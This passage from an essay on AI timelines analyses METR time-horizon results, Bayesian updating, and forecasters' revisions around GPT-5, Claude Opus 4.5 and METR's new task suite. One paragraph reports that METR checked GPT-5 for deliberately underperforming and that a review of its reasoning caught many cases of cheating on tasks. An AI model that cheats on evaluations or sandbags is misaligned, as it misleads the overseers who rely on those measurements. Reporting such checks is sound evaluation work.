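| 3.7 hours | 23% | 67% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
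| 6 hours | 57% | 40% | 3% | 39% | 27% |

A result of exactly 2.75 hours, which is on trend, cuts the left tail from 22% to 15%. The forecast changes because the forecaster had given fast a 25% chance, and an on-trend result is only a third as probable under fast as under trend. In this example, a model needs a horizon of about 3.7 hours, well above trend, to keep the left tail at 22%.

The table also reflects Greenblatt's point that results indicating fast progress are easier to recognise than results indicating slow progress. A result at the median for fast raises the probability of fast from 25% to 57%, while a result at the median for slow raises the probability of slow only from 20% to 34% and leaves trend as the most likely scenario.

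A 6-hour result would raise the left tail to 39%. This assumes the hypotheses are about the lasting rate of progress. If the forecaster thought the model might be a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate (a level shift), the tail should rise by less.

With twice the spread, a 2.28-hour result is only 1.5 times as probable under trend as under fast. The probability of fast then falls only to 18% instead of 6%, and the left tail falls only to 19%. A 6-hour result also changes the forecast less, raising the left tail to 27% instead of 39%. The wider spread is plausible for newer models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Measurement error alone therefore gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings.

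The later part of the forecast changes much less. Suppose the chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2040 is 80% under fast, 60% under trend and 45% under slow. The result of 2.28 hours then lowers the overall chance of full automation by 2040 from 62% to 58%, while the chance by 2029 falls from 22% to 13%. The highest and lowest chances under the three hypotheses differ by a factor of 20 for 2029 but by less than a factor of two for 2040, so shifting probability among the hypotheses mostly affects the early dates.

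### Forecasters with different priors

People who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on how strongly it predicts a result. When they do, any remaining dispute about what the result means comes from differences in their prior probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). This helps in arguments about AI, where priors vary widely.

Suppose an enthusiast assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to fast, trend and slow, while a sceptic assigns 5%, 75% and 20%. Both accept all the other numbers in the example. A result of 2.28 hours lowers the enthusiast's left tail from 40% to 21% and the sceptic's from 13% to 11%, so they still disagree, but by 10 points instead of 27. The enthusiast moves 19 points and the sceptic only 2, although both follow the same rule and use the same likelihoods. A sceptic who calls a release uninformative and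 an enthusiast who calls it a major disappointment may therefore both be right about their own forecasts.

### Why the absence of a fast result must count

Suppose a forecaster says that a 6-hour horizon would make early automation much more likely, but that a 2-hour horizon would leave the forecast unchanged. These statements can't both be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, explains the problem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis *H* and any possible observation *E*,

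$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

A forecaster's probability of fast progress before a release must equal the average of the probabilities they might have after seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If some outcomes would raise the probability, others must lower it.

In the example, let *H* be full automation of AI research by 2029, and let *E* be a measured horizon above 6 hours. Across the three hypotheses, the probability of *E* is about 16%. The left tail, which is the probability of *H*, would average 49% if *E* happened and 17% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.16 × 49% + 0.84 × 17%, or about 22%, which matches the original probability.

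How much the absence of a fast result should lower the tail depends on how probable that result was. If *p* is its probability,

$$\text{average fall without it} = \text{average rise with it} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The less likely a forecaster thought a fast result was, the less its absence should lower their probability of very fast progress. Suppose a fast result would raise that probability by 26 percentage points. If the forecaster gave the fast result a 16% chance, its absence lowers the probability by about 5 points. The drop would be about 1.4 points if the chance were only 5%, and about 17 points if it were 40%.

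The 17% here is higher than the 13% in the earlier calculation because "not above 6 hours" is less specific than "2.28 hours". It includes results such as 5 hours, which would have raised the left tail to 32%. Whenever possible, a forecaster should use the actual measurement, not just whether it passed a threshold.

Conservation allows a fall in the left tail to be more likely than a rise. In the example, there is a 62% chance that the horizon will be below 3.7 hours and the left tail will fall. The falls are limited, because the tail can't go much below 10% while trend and slow remain possible, whereas a spectacular result could more than double it. So a forecaster with a modest probability on very fast progress should expect most releases to lower it slightly and a few to raise it a lot. A run of small downward revisions is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting.

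It would be a mistake to expect the probability to fall on average and still wait to lower it. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry with the same title as Yudkowsky's essay, recommends that anyone who can anticipate the direction of an update make it immediately. In July, Greenblatt suspected that he was still relying on old beliefs about short timelines, and that the evidence already available in 2025 should have moved him further from them. He planned to reassess two to six weeks after GPT-5's release, when its abilities would be clearer. That was a sensible time to evaluate GPT-5, but he should have made any correction based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4 without waiting.

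### When a release justifies a large update

The probability of fast progress fell from 25% to 6% because of several favourable assumptions, including that the release tested the fast hypothesis well. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was a fairly good test, since it was arguably OpenAI's first major release since o3 and should help show whether the company had easy gains left in agentic software engineering. Grok 4 was a worse test because xAI might have trained it badly.

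To include this doubt in the calculation, suppose that even if fast is true, there is a 50% chance that this model doesn't benefit from the new methods and performs like an ordinary model on trend. The probability factor for 2.28 hours under fast is then halfway between 0.177 and 0.937, or 0.557, and the probability of fast falls only to 17%. The doubt justifies a small update here, but it also weakens good news as evidence, because a spectacular result is less probable under fast if only half of the models would show the effect.

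The fast hypothesis also has to be specific. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in August that very fast progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. If the example used 8 hours instead of 6 as the median for fast progress, the same result would cut the probability of fast progress to 2%, while a median of 4 hours would leave it at 17%. Someone who never says how fast they expect progress to be can always choose the lower median after a disappointing release and keep believing in fast progress.

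This is why it matters that the prediction comes first. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life proved an accused woman's guilt, and so did a good life, because witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. People at each trial heard only one half of the argument, so they could miss that the opposite evidence would have led to the same verdict.

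If a weak release suggests that the company is keeping its best model secret, then a strong release must suggest less hidden progress, and a forecaster should be willing to say so beforehand. Secrecy might explain a given weak release, but a forecaster who considers it only when a release is weak can treat any release as evidence of fast progress. Greenblatt's written numbers made such reinterpretation harder. He did correct them, but the changes follow from using 1.5 hours instead of 2 for o3.

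METR does something similar when it assesses whether a model is dangerous. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR first checked whether the model fitted the historical trend or was a "surprising trend-break". It then extrapolated the trend and compared the predicted abilities with the threats it was concerned about. Because the prediction comes from the existing trend, METR doesn't have to decide after each release what would have counted as a surprise.

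The measurement must also be precise enough for the question. The gap between 2.28 and 2.75 hours is about 17%, and METR advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best, so a headline that GPT-5 was "below trend" would mostly reflect noise. The gap between 2.28 and 6 hours is much larger than the usual error, so the same measurement can be good evidence against fast progress but poor evidence for slow progress.

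Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates, because part of the error is shared and cancels out. Going from 1.5 to 2.28 hours is about 0.6 doublings. One doubling would have been on trend, and Greenblatt's threshold for very fast progress was two.

But the same shared errors mean that several releases are not independent evidence. Suppose a second company releases a model shortly afterwards, the forecaster's predictions for it are the same, and it is also measured at 2.28 hours. If the two results were independent, the forecaster could apply Bayes' rule twice, and the probability of fast progress would fall from 6% to about 1%. If both results deviated from their medians for exactly the same reasons, the second would add no information. With a correlation of 0.5 between the deviations, the two results provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent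 ones, and the probability falls to a little under 4%.

Some correlation is almost certain. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models in how often they succeeded on each task. Much of this arises because long tasks are harder for every model. But the differences between actual success rates and those predicted from each model's time horizon still had an average correlation of 0.40, so models share strengths and weaknesses that task length doesn't explain. Companies also use similar training methods and may run into the same obstacles at the same time.

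A forecaster can also count evidence twice through the prior. If their 25% probability of fast progress already reflects the disappointing releases earlier in 2025, they should update only on the new information GPT-5 provides. Even independent bad news has a diminishing effect. In the example, the first result of 2.28 hours lowers the left tail from 22% to 13%, but a second, independent result of 2.28 hours lowers it only to 10%, because most of the remaining tail comes from the chance that ordinary progress will be enough.

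People can easily mistake a change in a forecast that built up over months for a response to the latest model. Greenblatt revised his timelines after GPT-5 came out, but he explained in a reply on the Redwood Research blog that most of the update did not come from GPT-5. The release had given him a reason to write up what he had learned over the year.

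## GPT-5 and the retreat from very short timelines, August to October 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR measured its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. No earlier model had a longer one, but the result was slightly below Greenblatt's guess of 2.75 hours and far below the 6 hours he would have taken as a sign of unusually fast progress. Over the next three months, many people who had expected the automation of AI research very soon moved their forecasts later, partly because of GPT-5.

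### METR's measurement of GPT-5

The measurement had wide error bars. In *GPT-5*, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI, gives METR's range as 1 to 4.5 hours. He had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, so the result was well within what he expected. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 26 minutes, and a comment in *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong thread that followed METR's results, gives an interval of 8 to 65 minutes. METR made these measurements on its original task suite and later re-measured GPT-5 on an enlarged one.

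GPT-5 failed some runs because a few tasks were ambiguous or required tools that the AI agent didn't have. Another comment in the same thread puts the horizon at 161 minutes, or 2 hours 41 minutes, without these failures. When METR tested a later OpenAI model, it found that dropping seven faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, which would make it roughly 2 hours 55 minutes. But METR calls this procedure highly biased, because it looked for faults only in failed runs and so would miss any faulty tasks that let a model pass when it shouldn't.

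The figure of 2 hours 41 minutes almost matches Greenblatt's guess. But he had started from an uncorrected horizon for o3, which the faulty tasks probably lowered too. Removing the seven tasks raised the horizons of GPT-5 and the later model by about the same proportion, so the correction doesn't make progress between models look much faster.

METR also checked whether GPT-5 might be underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. GPT-5 failed every attempt at two software projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

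The result was consistent with some fast scenarios. In the simplest version of the *AI 2027* model, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and first doubles after 4.5 months, so it reaches about 32 minutes by early August whether or not later doublings take less time. GPT-5's 26 minutes was slightly below that, but well within the margin of error. The superexponential and exponential curves had hardly separated by then, so GPT-5 could not distinguish between them. It was much better evidence against a sudden jump in 2025.

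### Greenblatt's revised forecast

Greenblatt had thought such a jump was plausible, and in his August post for Redwood Research he lowered his estimate of the chance of early automation. He published probabilities that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 and by the start of 2033, which imply the following distribution.

| Full automation of AI research | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast in August 2025 |
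|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt became much more doubtful about full automation in the next three years, but hardly changed his mind about the years after that. His probability of full automation before 2029, the left tail, fell from 25% to 15%, while his probability of it before 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Half of the ten points that left the tail went to the next four years. If full automation has not happened by the start of 2029, his old forecast gave it a 33% chance of happening in the following four years (25/75), and his new one gives it 35% (30/85).

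He also wrote that full automation within three years now looked about half as likely as before. This is a slightly bigger change than the one in the table, because three years from August 2025 is a few months before 2029.

The METR data did not show a slowdown. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which would make progress in 2025 about 50% faster than the historical rate. METR's *Progress Report*, from the same summer, also says that capabilities may have been advancing faster than the long-term trend.

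Even the 135 days might exaggerate the current pace. Greenblatt counted o3 as a 2025 model because OpenAI released it in April, although it had announced the model in December 2024. He thought the data fitted a one-time bump from o3 followed by progress at close to the historical rate. The thread on METR's results lists o3 at 92 minutes and GPT-5 at 137, an increase of 0.57 doublings in 113 days:

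$$\frac{113}{\log_2(137/92)} \approx 197 \text{ days per doubling}$$

That doubling time is close to the historical 210 days, so it fits a level shift. But an estimate from two models is sensitive to small measurement errors. If GPT-5's true horizon had been 20% longer and o3's the same, the doubling time would be about 135 days, the faster pace. Greenblatt claimed only that the data were consistent with a bump, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

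For the next two years or so, he expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, a pace between the historical rate and the 2025 rate. Starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon, that pace would bring the horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028.

### Why 2029 now looked too early

Greenblatt divided the path to full automation into three parts. The first was reaching an 80% horizon of one month, which he thought AI was unlikely to do by the start of 2028. He calculated that meeting that date would require an average doubling time of 96 days.

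GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes allows a rough check of Greenblatt's 96-day doubling time. Reaching 160 hours, about a working month, by the start of 2028 would take 8.5 doublings in the 877 days after GPT-5's release, or one every 103 days. Greenblatt's figure implies slightly more than nine doublings, so he may have used a lower starting point or a longer month. The table shows the horizons that various doubling times would produce, starting from 26 minutes.

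| Average doubling time | 80% horizon at the start of 2028 | 80% horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 8 hours | July 2030 |
| 170 days (Greenblatt's expectation) | 15 hours | July 2029 |
| 135 days (2025) | 39 hours | October 2028 |
| 96 days (Greenblatt's requirement) | 240 hours | November 2027 |

At the speed Greenblatt expected, AI would reliably do tasks that take a person about two working days by the start of 2028. Even if the fast pace of 2025 continued, it would reach only tasks of about a working week. Very short timelines therefore required progress to become substantially faster than in 2025. Greenblatt gave that about a 25% chance, and said he had thought it much more likely at the start of 2025.

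Greenblatt's median estimate was that, once AI reached a month-long horizon, it would take about two more years to fully automate research engineering, the technical work of building and running AI experiments. This estimate already allowed for AI speeding up AI research. He then expected another three months to a year and a half before AI could do the rest of the research as well.

He thought AI would cross both gaps faster if the month-long horizon arrived early. But a quick move from month-long tasks to full automation of research engineering might mean that research engineering was surprisingly easy to automate. In that case, automating the rest of AI research would probably be further away than usual, because success at the engineering would imply less about other abilities.

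His 15% seems slightly high given this argument. He gave the month-long horizon a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, and thought it unlikely that full automation would follow by the end of that year. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, this path contributes at most 12.5 points. The remaining 2.5 points or more have to come from scenarios in which the month-long horizon arrives during 2028 and full automation follows within months, which is possible after a large breakthrough but leaves very little time.

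Greenblatt wrote that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now involved a reasonably large break from the trend, rather than steady fast progress with mostly known methods. An on-trend model release can't do much more to lower the probability of such scenarios, since it is weak evidence about whether someone will discover a new method next year.

### Why the same evidence supported fast progress later

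At the start of 2025, forecasters also had to consider that AI might be near the top of an S-curve, where fast growth levels off. Greenblatt took progress in 2025 as evidence against a levelling-off shortly after GPT-4. Several more doublings had arrived on or ahead of schedule, which gave him more reason to extrapolate the trend for years.

This could have raised his chance of full automation by 2033. At 170 days per doubling, models would reach the month-long horizon in mid-2029. Adding his two-year median for research engineering and up to a year and a half for the rest gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Because these delays are right-skewed, the median for the whole path is probably later than the sum of the medians, which is consistent with his 45% chance of full automation by 2033.

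Greenblatt thought the case for raising the 2033 figure was reasonable, but that the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed it. The year's releases made both very fast and very slow progress less likely, and he lowered his probability of very fast progress more because he had been too optimistic about it.

He was still unsure about the trend itself. Companies had not scaled up RL for long enough to show that the gains would continue, and pretraining seemed to give weaker returns than before. Growth in computing power would probably start to slow near the end of his four-year extrapolation. But horizons might also grow superexponentially as AI became more general.

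That last possibility was one of his two biggest disagreements with Kokotajlo. They considered a scenario in which superexponential growth makes doubling times average 85 days, half of 170, until AI reaches the month-long 80% horizon. Greenblatt gave this a 10% or 15% chance and said Kokotajlo's figure was more like 35%. Starting from GPT-5's 26 minutes, the horizon would then reach a working month in about August 2027. So Kokotajlo's 35% for this scenario alone was higher than Greenblatt's total of 25% for reaching the milestone by 2028.

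Greenblatt had three reasons for expecting the acceleration to come later. First, a plain exponential still fitted the past doublings well and was the simpler hypothesis. Second, he thought that, for people, tasks of a few months require the same skills as tasks of a few years, while tasks of a day or a week do not, so the extra benefit from general skills should appear at horizons of months. Third, he expected generality to come later for AI than for people. The last two reasons are intuitions about skills, and no model in 2025 had a horizon long enough to test them.

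They also disagreed about what would happen after AI reached a month-long horizon. Greenblatt thought full automation of research engineering would probably come more than a year later. This disagreement is about how well benchmark results carry over to real work, so the two could still have disagreed about 2029 even if GPT-5's measured horizon had been much longer.

### What other people concluded

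The December 2024 demonstration of o3 had suggested to some people that companies could scale up reasoning models very quickly and make very rapid progress in 2025. Wildeford thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against this, though he kept his median date for AGI at 2033. He argued that GPT-5 should have been a leap if the idea were right. Instead, it was in line with existing trends on METR's tasks and in mathematics, and scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

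Wildeford could keep his median and give up on the fastest scenarios without contradicting himself. One of his readers objected that an on-trend result should reduce the uncertainty without changing the mean arrival time. Since the mean is usually later than the median, this would move the median later, towards the mean. But the mean need not stay fixed. In the earlier example, AI might need two, three or six years. If a result rules out the fastest and slowest cases, the median remains three years, the mean falls from 3.7 to 3, and the chance of arrival within two years falls from a third to zero.

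In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi similarly considered GPT-5 strong evidence against very rapid scenarios and weak evidence for slower progress in general. He also thought many people were overreacting, often by treating the release as confirmation of what they already believed. He suggested that fewer invented facts and other errors might explain the whole improvement on METR's tasks, without much increase in underlying intelligence.

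The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more negative in *GPT-5 hot take*. He acknowledged good progress in many areas, but saw no giant leap after almost three years and billions of dollars. Grok 4 still beat GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and he thought none of the problems he had expected to remain unsolved had been solved. AGI in 2027 seemed less likely to him every day.

Marcus, Zvi and Greenblatt all came to see very fast progress by 2027 as less likely, but they disagreed about what GPT-5 implied for later years. Marcus took it as support for his view that scaling alone won't produce AGI. But someone who believed in continued scaling would also have predicted roughly this result, since GPT-5's time horizon was on the existing trend.

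Many people who complained about GPT-5 compared it with the wrong thing. The name had led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, and people who had already seen those models noticed only the last small step. Others judged GPT-5 by the version that answers without extended reasoning. The system that chooses between versions also broke for part of the first day, so some users got worse answers than OpenAI intended.

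In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi warned that people in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AGI was no longer a concern. The title refers to January 2025, when people overreacted in the opposite direction to a good but not leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American government was already focused on selling chips and winning market share, and Zvi worried that disappointment with GPT-5 would become another argument for ignoring AGI. Greenblatt's forecast didn't support that argument, since it still gave full automation of AI research a 45% chance by 2033.

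### Did people read too much into one product?

A reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether he was overreacting to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or avoid alarming the public, while it kept developing something better.

Good evidence supports the part about cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company could have made another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve it to everyone who would want it, so it aimed for a smart, useful model that was also cheap to run. Zvi, who quotes him, thought OpenAI was simply serving its customers, most of whom pay nothing, and that the choice did not show it had given up on more capable models.

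Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model OpenAI had released in February 2025. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before.

Epoch AI attributes this to the returns to post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL. Until recently, companies typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can instead cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that depends on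 the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and competition left it little time. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The company's compute budget for research and development still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although these totals are uncertain.

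How much this weakens the case against very fast progress depends on where someone expected that progress to come from. In early 2025, Greenblatt had thought it might come from more RL compute, better training on multi-step software work, or larger pretraining runs. GPT-5 was a fair test of the first two, because OpenAI had concentrated its effort on post-training, but a poor test of larger pretraining. Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among several serious training runs much bigger than GPT-4's that had produced no very large jump, but Epoch AI's estimate makes it a weaker example.

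Greenblatt took OpenAI's choice of a smaller model as a sign that the company saw weak returns to pretraining compared with RL. Epoch AI gave a less discouraging explanation, that the next dollar can be better spent on post-training even if pretraining still works. It expected the next major GPT model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon take up so much of the compute budget that it couldn't keep growing as quickly unless the total budget grew too.

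Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated these possibilities in a comment that Zvi quotes. OpenAI might have skipped a larger pretrained model because more pretraining no longer helped much, because the next step was taking longer, or because customers didn't need it. AGI might require better pretrained models, or RL might be enough. Of the six combinations, only the one where more pretraining no longer helps much and AGI requires better pretrained models gives much reason for longer timelines. Hobbhahn expected short timelines mainly because of RL, so he changed his forecast very little. His argument works well for pretraining but is less convincing for RL, since GPT-5 was also evidence about how quickly RL was improving models.

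OpenAI may also have had stronger models than it released. A comment on the Redwood Research blog pointed out that, before GPT-5 came out, the company warned it would be many months before it released a model with the mathematical ability behind its Olympiad result. The warning deserves some weight because OpenAI gave it before the disappointing result, not afterward as an excuse.

But an unreleased model would have to be far ahead of GPT-5 to keep the early dates plausible. Suppose OpenAI's best internal model already had an 80% horizon twice as long as GPT-5's, a lead of about six months at Greenblatt's expected rate of progress. Reaching a month-long horizon by the start of 2028 would then require 7.5 more doublings instead of 8.5, or one every 117 days, which is still faster than the horizon doubled in 2025.

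Greenblatt answered the reader's objection by saying that most of his update came from the rest of 2025. The earlier releases had different developers and purposes, so OpenAI's commercial choices can't explain them all. But GPT-5 alone justified a much smaller change than Greenblatt's ten points for a forecaster who had already taken those releases into account.

The same reader complained that SWE-bench and METR's tasks cover only a narrow part of software engineering. That is a good reason to distrust the dates in the table above, but it doesn't make very early automation more likely. If AI does better on tidy benchmark tasks than on ordinary work, automation is further away than the horizons suggest.

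### The pessimism of autumn 2025

The next major release was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September. Its 50% horizon was 113 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. In the LessWrong thread, tdko concluded that the faster exponential some people had expected from longer reasoning had not held up, but allowed that a new result might soon prove this wrong.

Someone replied that this compared Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released about 130 days before Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of 68 minutes. The increase from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 implies a doubling time of about 177 days, almost exactly what Greenblatt expected for the whole field. Sonnet 4.5 was another disappointment for anyone who expected a sharp acceleration, but it didn't indicate that progress had stopped.

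Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), that AGI timelines in the second half of 2025 became even longer than they had been before reasoning models appeared. The expected date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus also moved back by more than two years over 2025.

One reason was that reasoning models failed to generalise as hoped. Companies had trained them on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and many people hoped the skills would carry over to work that is harder to check. That had happened before, when training models to follow instructions improved their behaviour across almost everything users asked for. But the reasoning models did not suddenly become good at booking flights or organising events. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin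 that this had lengthened his timelines, because such generalisation had been one plausible route to unexpectedly rapid gains.

Wiblin's next reason was that companies would struggle to keep improving reasoning models by letting them think for longer. The models had improved partly because they reasoned better and partly because they had more time to think, and he cited work by Toby Ord that attributed more than two thirds of the improvement to longer thinking. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question, but going from one minute to a hundred would require more chips than the world had, at least for ordinary use. Some AI agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer.

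GPT-5 had mostly removed scenarios in which progress speeds up, but a limit on thinking time would slow the central scenario as well. As a rough illustration, suppose longer thinking had supplied two thirds of the doublings in METR's time horizon and nothing replaced it. The doubling time would triple from 135 days to about 400, and the 80% horizon would not reach a month until about 2035.

More RL training looked like a possible substitute, because a company pays for training once rather than for every question. But RL is inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a hard problem and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps helped. Ord estimated that RL might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. Companies had gained a lot by expanding RL from almost nothing, but they did not have the chips to expand it another thousandfold.

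These estimates did not fully support the pessimism based on them. In a later update to the episode, Wiblin reported Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A method that is too expensive to use with the best new model may therefore soon be affordable. OpenAI spent $4,500 per question on a difficult reasoning test in late 2024 and matched that performance a year later for $11 per question. The one-millionth figure also relied on limited data about early reasoning models. Several researchers told Wiblin that efficiency was the wrong comparison, because RL had enabled models to do long tasks at which older models almost always failed, however long they thought.

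People had also noticed that impressive demonstrations were not changing most workplaces. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with and without early-2025 AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR gave some of the same kind of work to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Wiblin suggested that one reason impressive demonstrations had not changed most workplaces was that AI systems don't learn on the job as a new employee does.

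Other doubts were about automating AI research. Much of the work at AI companies is not software engineering, so even free and instant coding might speed up research only modestly before something else limited it. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company whose AI writes nearly all its code may need that help just to keep progressing at its old speed.

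He was not very confident in this explanation for the change of mood, and rejected the stronger claim that GPT-5 showed AI progress had stopped. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 was in the middle of a trend that had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Forecasters with short timelines had predicted 2025's benchmark results fairly accurately on average, but badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the actual figure was $30 billion.

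Wiblin also pointed out that AI companies had met diminishing returns several times before. Each time, they had found something else to scale up, first pretraining, then training on human feedback, then reasoning, but nobody knew whether they would manage it again. When he recorded the episode in January 2026, he said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, but only with surprising breakthroughs or faster progress, and thought it began to look plausible in 2029 or 2030.

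## The return of the fast scenarios, November 2025 to March 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, while many forecasters were still moving their dates later. In December METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's. That doubling took 109 days, whereas Greenblatt had expected 170. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then also exceeded his expectations, and by April 2026 he had reversed nearly all of his August revision. But METR changed its test during the same months, and part of the apparent acceleration came from that change.

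### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

The result for Opus 4.5 was too uncertain to prove much by itself. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where it was measuring the 2025 models. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained for them unintentionally.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, used Opus 4.5 as the starting point for a forecast on 14 January. Her median for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She explained her reasoning in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She started from five hours and assumed two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, then added a little in case the trend had become faster.

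| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon after a year, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours |
| 118 days | 2024 to early 2025 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

Even Cotra's 80th percentile was below what the pace since 2024 implied, so she had given less than a 20% chance to the recent trend continuing. She concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year instead of the previous seven. That would have worked better in this case, but a single year contains few frontier models. Anyone who had extrapolated from the few months before October 2025 would have expected slow progress.

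### New tasks change the old results

On 29 January METR replaced its test suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours grew from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. It then recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, including these four (in minutes, with 95% intervals).

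| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3. The original figures give a doubling time of 204 days between them, close to the 197 days in the previous section, which came from slightly different estimates. The new figures give

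$$\frac{113}{\log_2(214/121)} \approx 137 \text{ days per doubling}$$

For the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time changes in the opposite direction, from 102 days on the original tasks to 188 on the new ones. On the new tasks, progress was therefore faster from o3 to GPT-5 than from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the reverse of the pattern on the original tasks.

The intervals are too wide to say which is right. If GPT-5 was at the bottom of its new interval and o3 was at the top of its own, GPT-5 was the weaker model. At the opposite extremes, the horizon doubled every 42 days. The true uncertainty is smaller than these extremes suggest because the two models' estimates share some errors, but it still easily covers both 137 and 204 days.

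The new figures weaken one part of the August 2025 interpretation. Greenblatt had noted that the data were consistent with a one-time bump from o3 followed by progress near the historical rate. A doubling time of 137 days gives no sign that progress returned to that rate after o3.

The evidence against a sudden jump holds up much better. Greenblatt's threshold for unusually fast progress was two doublings beyond o3, and GPT-5 was 0.82 doublings beyond o3 on the new tasks, compared with 0.55 on the original ones. In the invented Bayesian example, 0.82 doublings would raise the horizon from 1.5 hours to 2.65 hours, and the left tail would have fallen from 22% to about 15%, instead of 13%. METR's remeasurement therefore only slightly changes how much it was sensible to update in August.

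The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models before GPT-4. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), the update confirmed that progress had sped up since 2024, but progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute.

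The new task suite shares many tasks with the old one and mostly covers the same models, so it is far from an independent check, and "confirmed" is too strong. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new suite produced a shorter horizon for GPT-4 and a longer one for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which changes the trend slightly. In January, a forecaster who used these doubling times would have moved to earlier dates even without results from any new model.

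### Claude Opus 4.6

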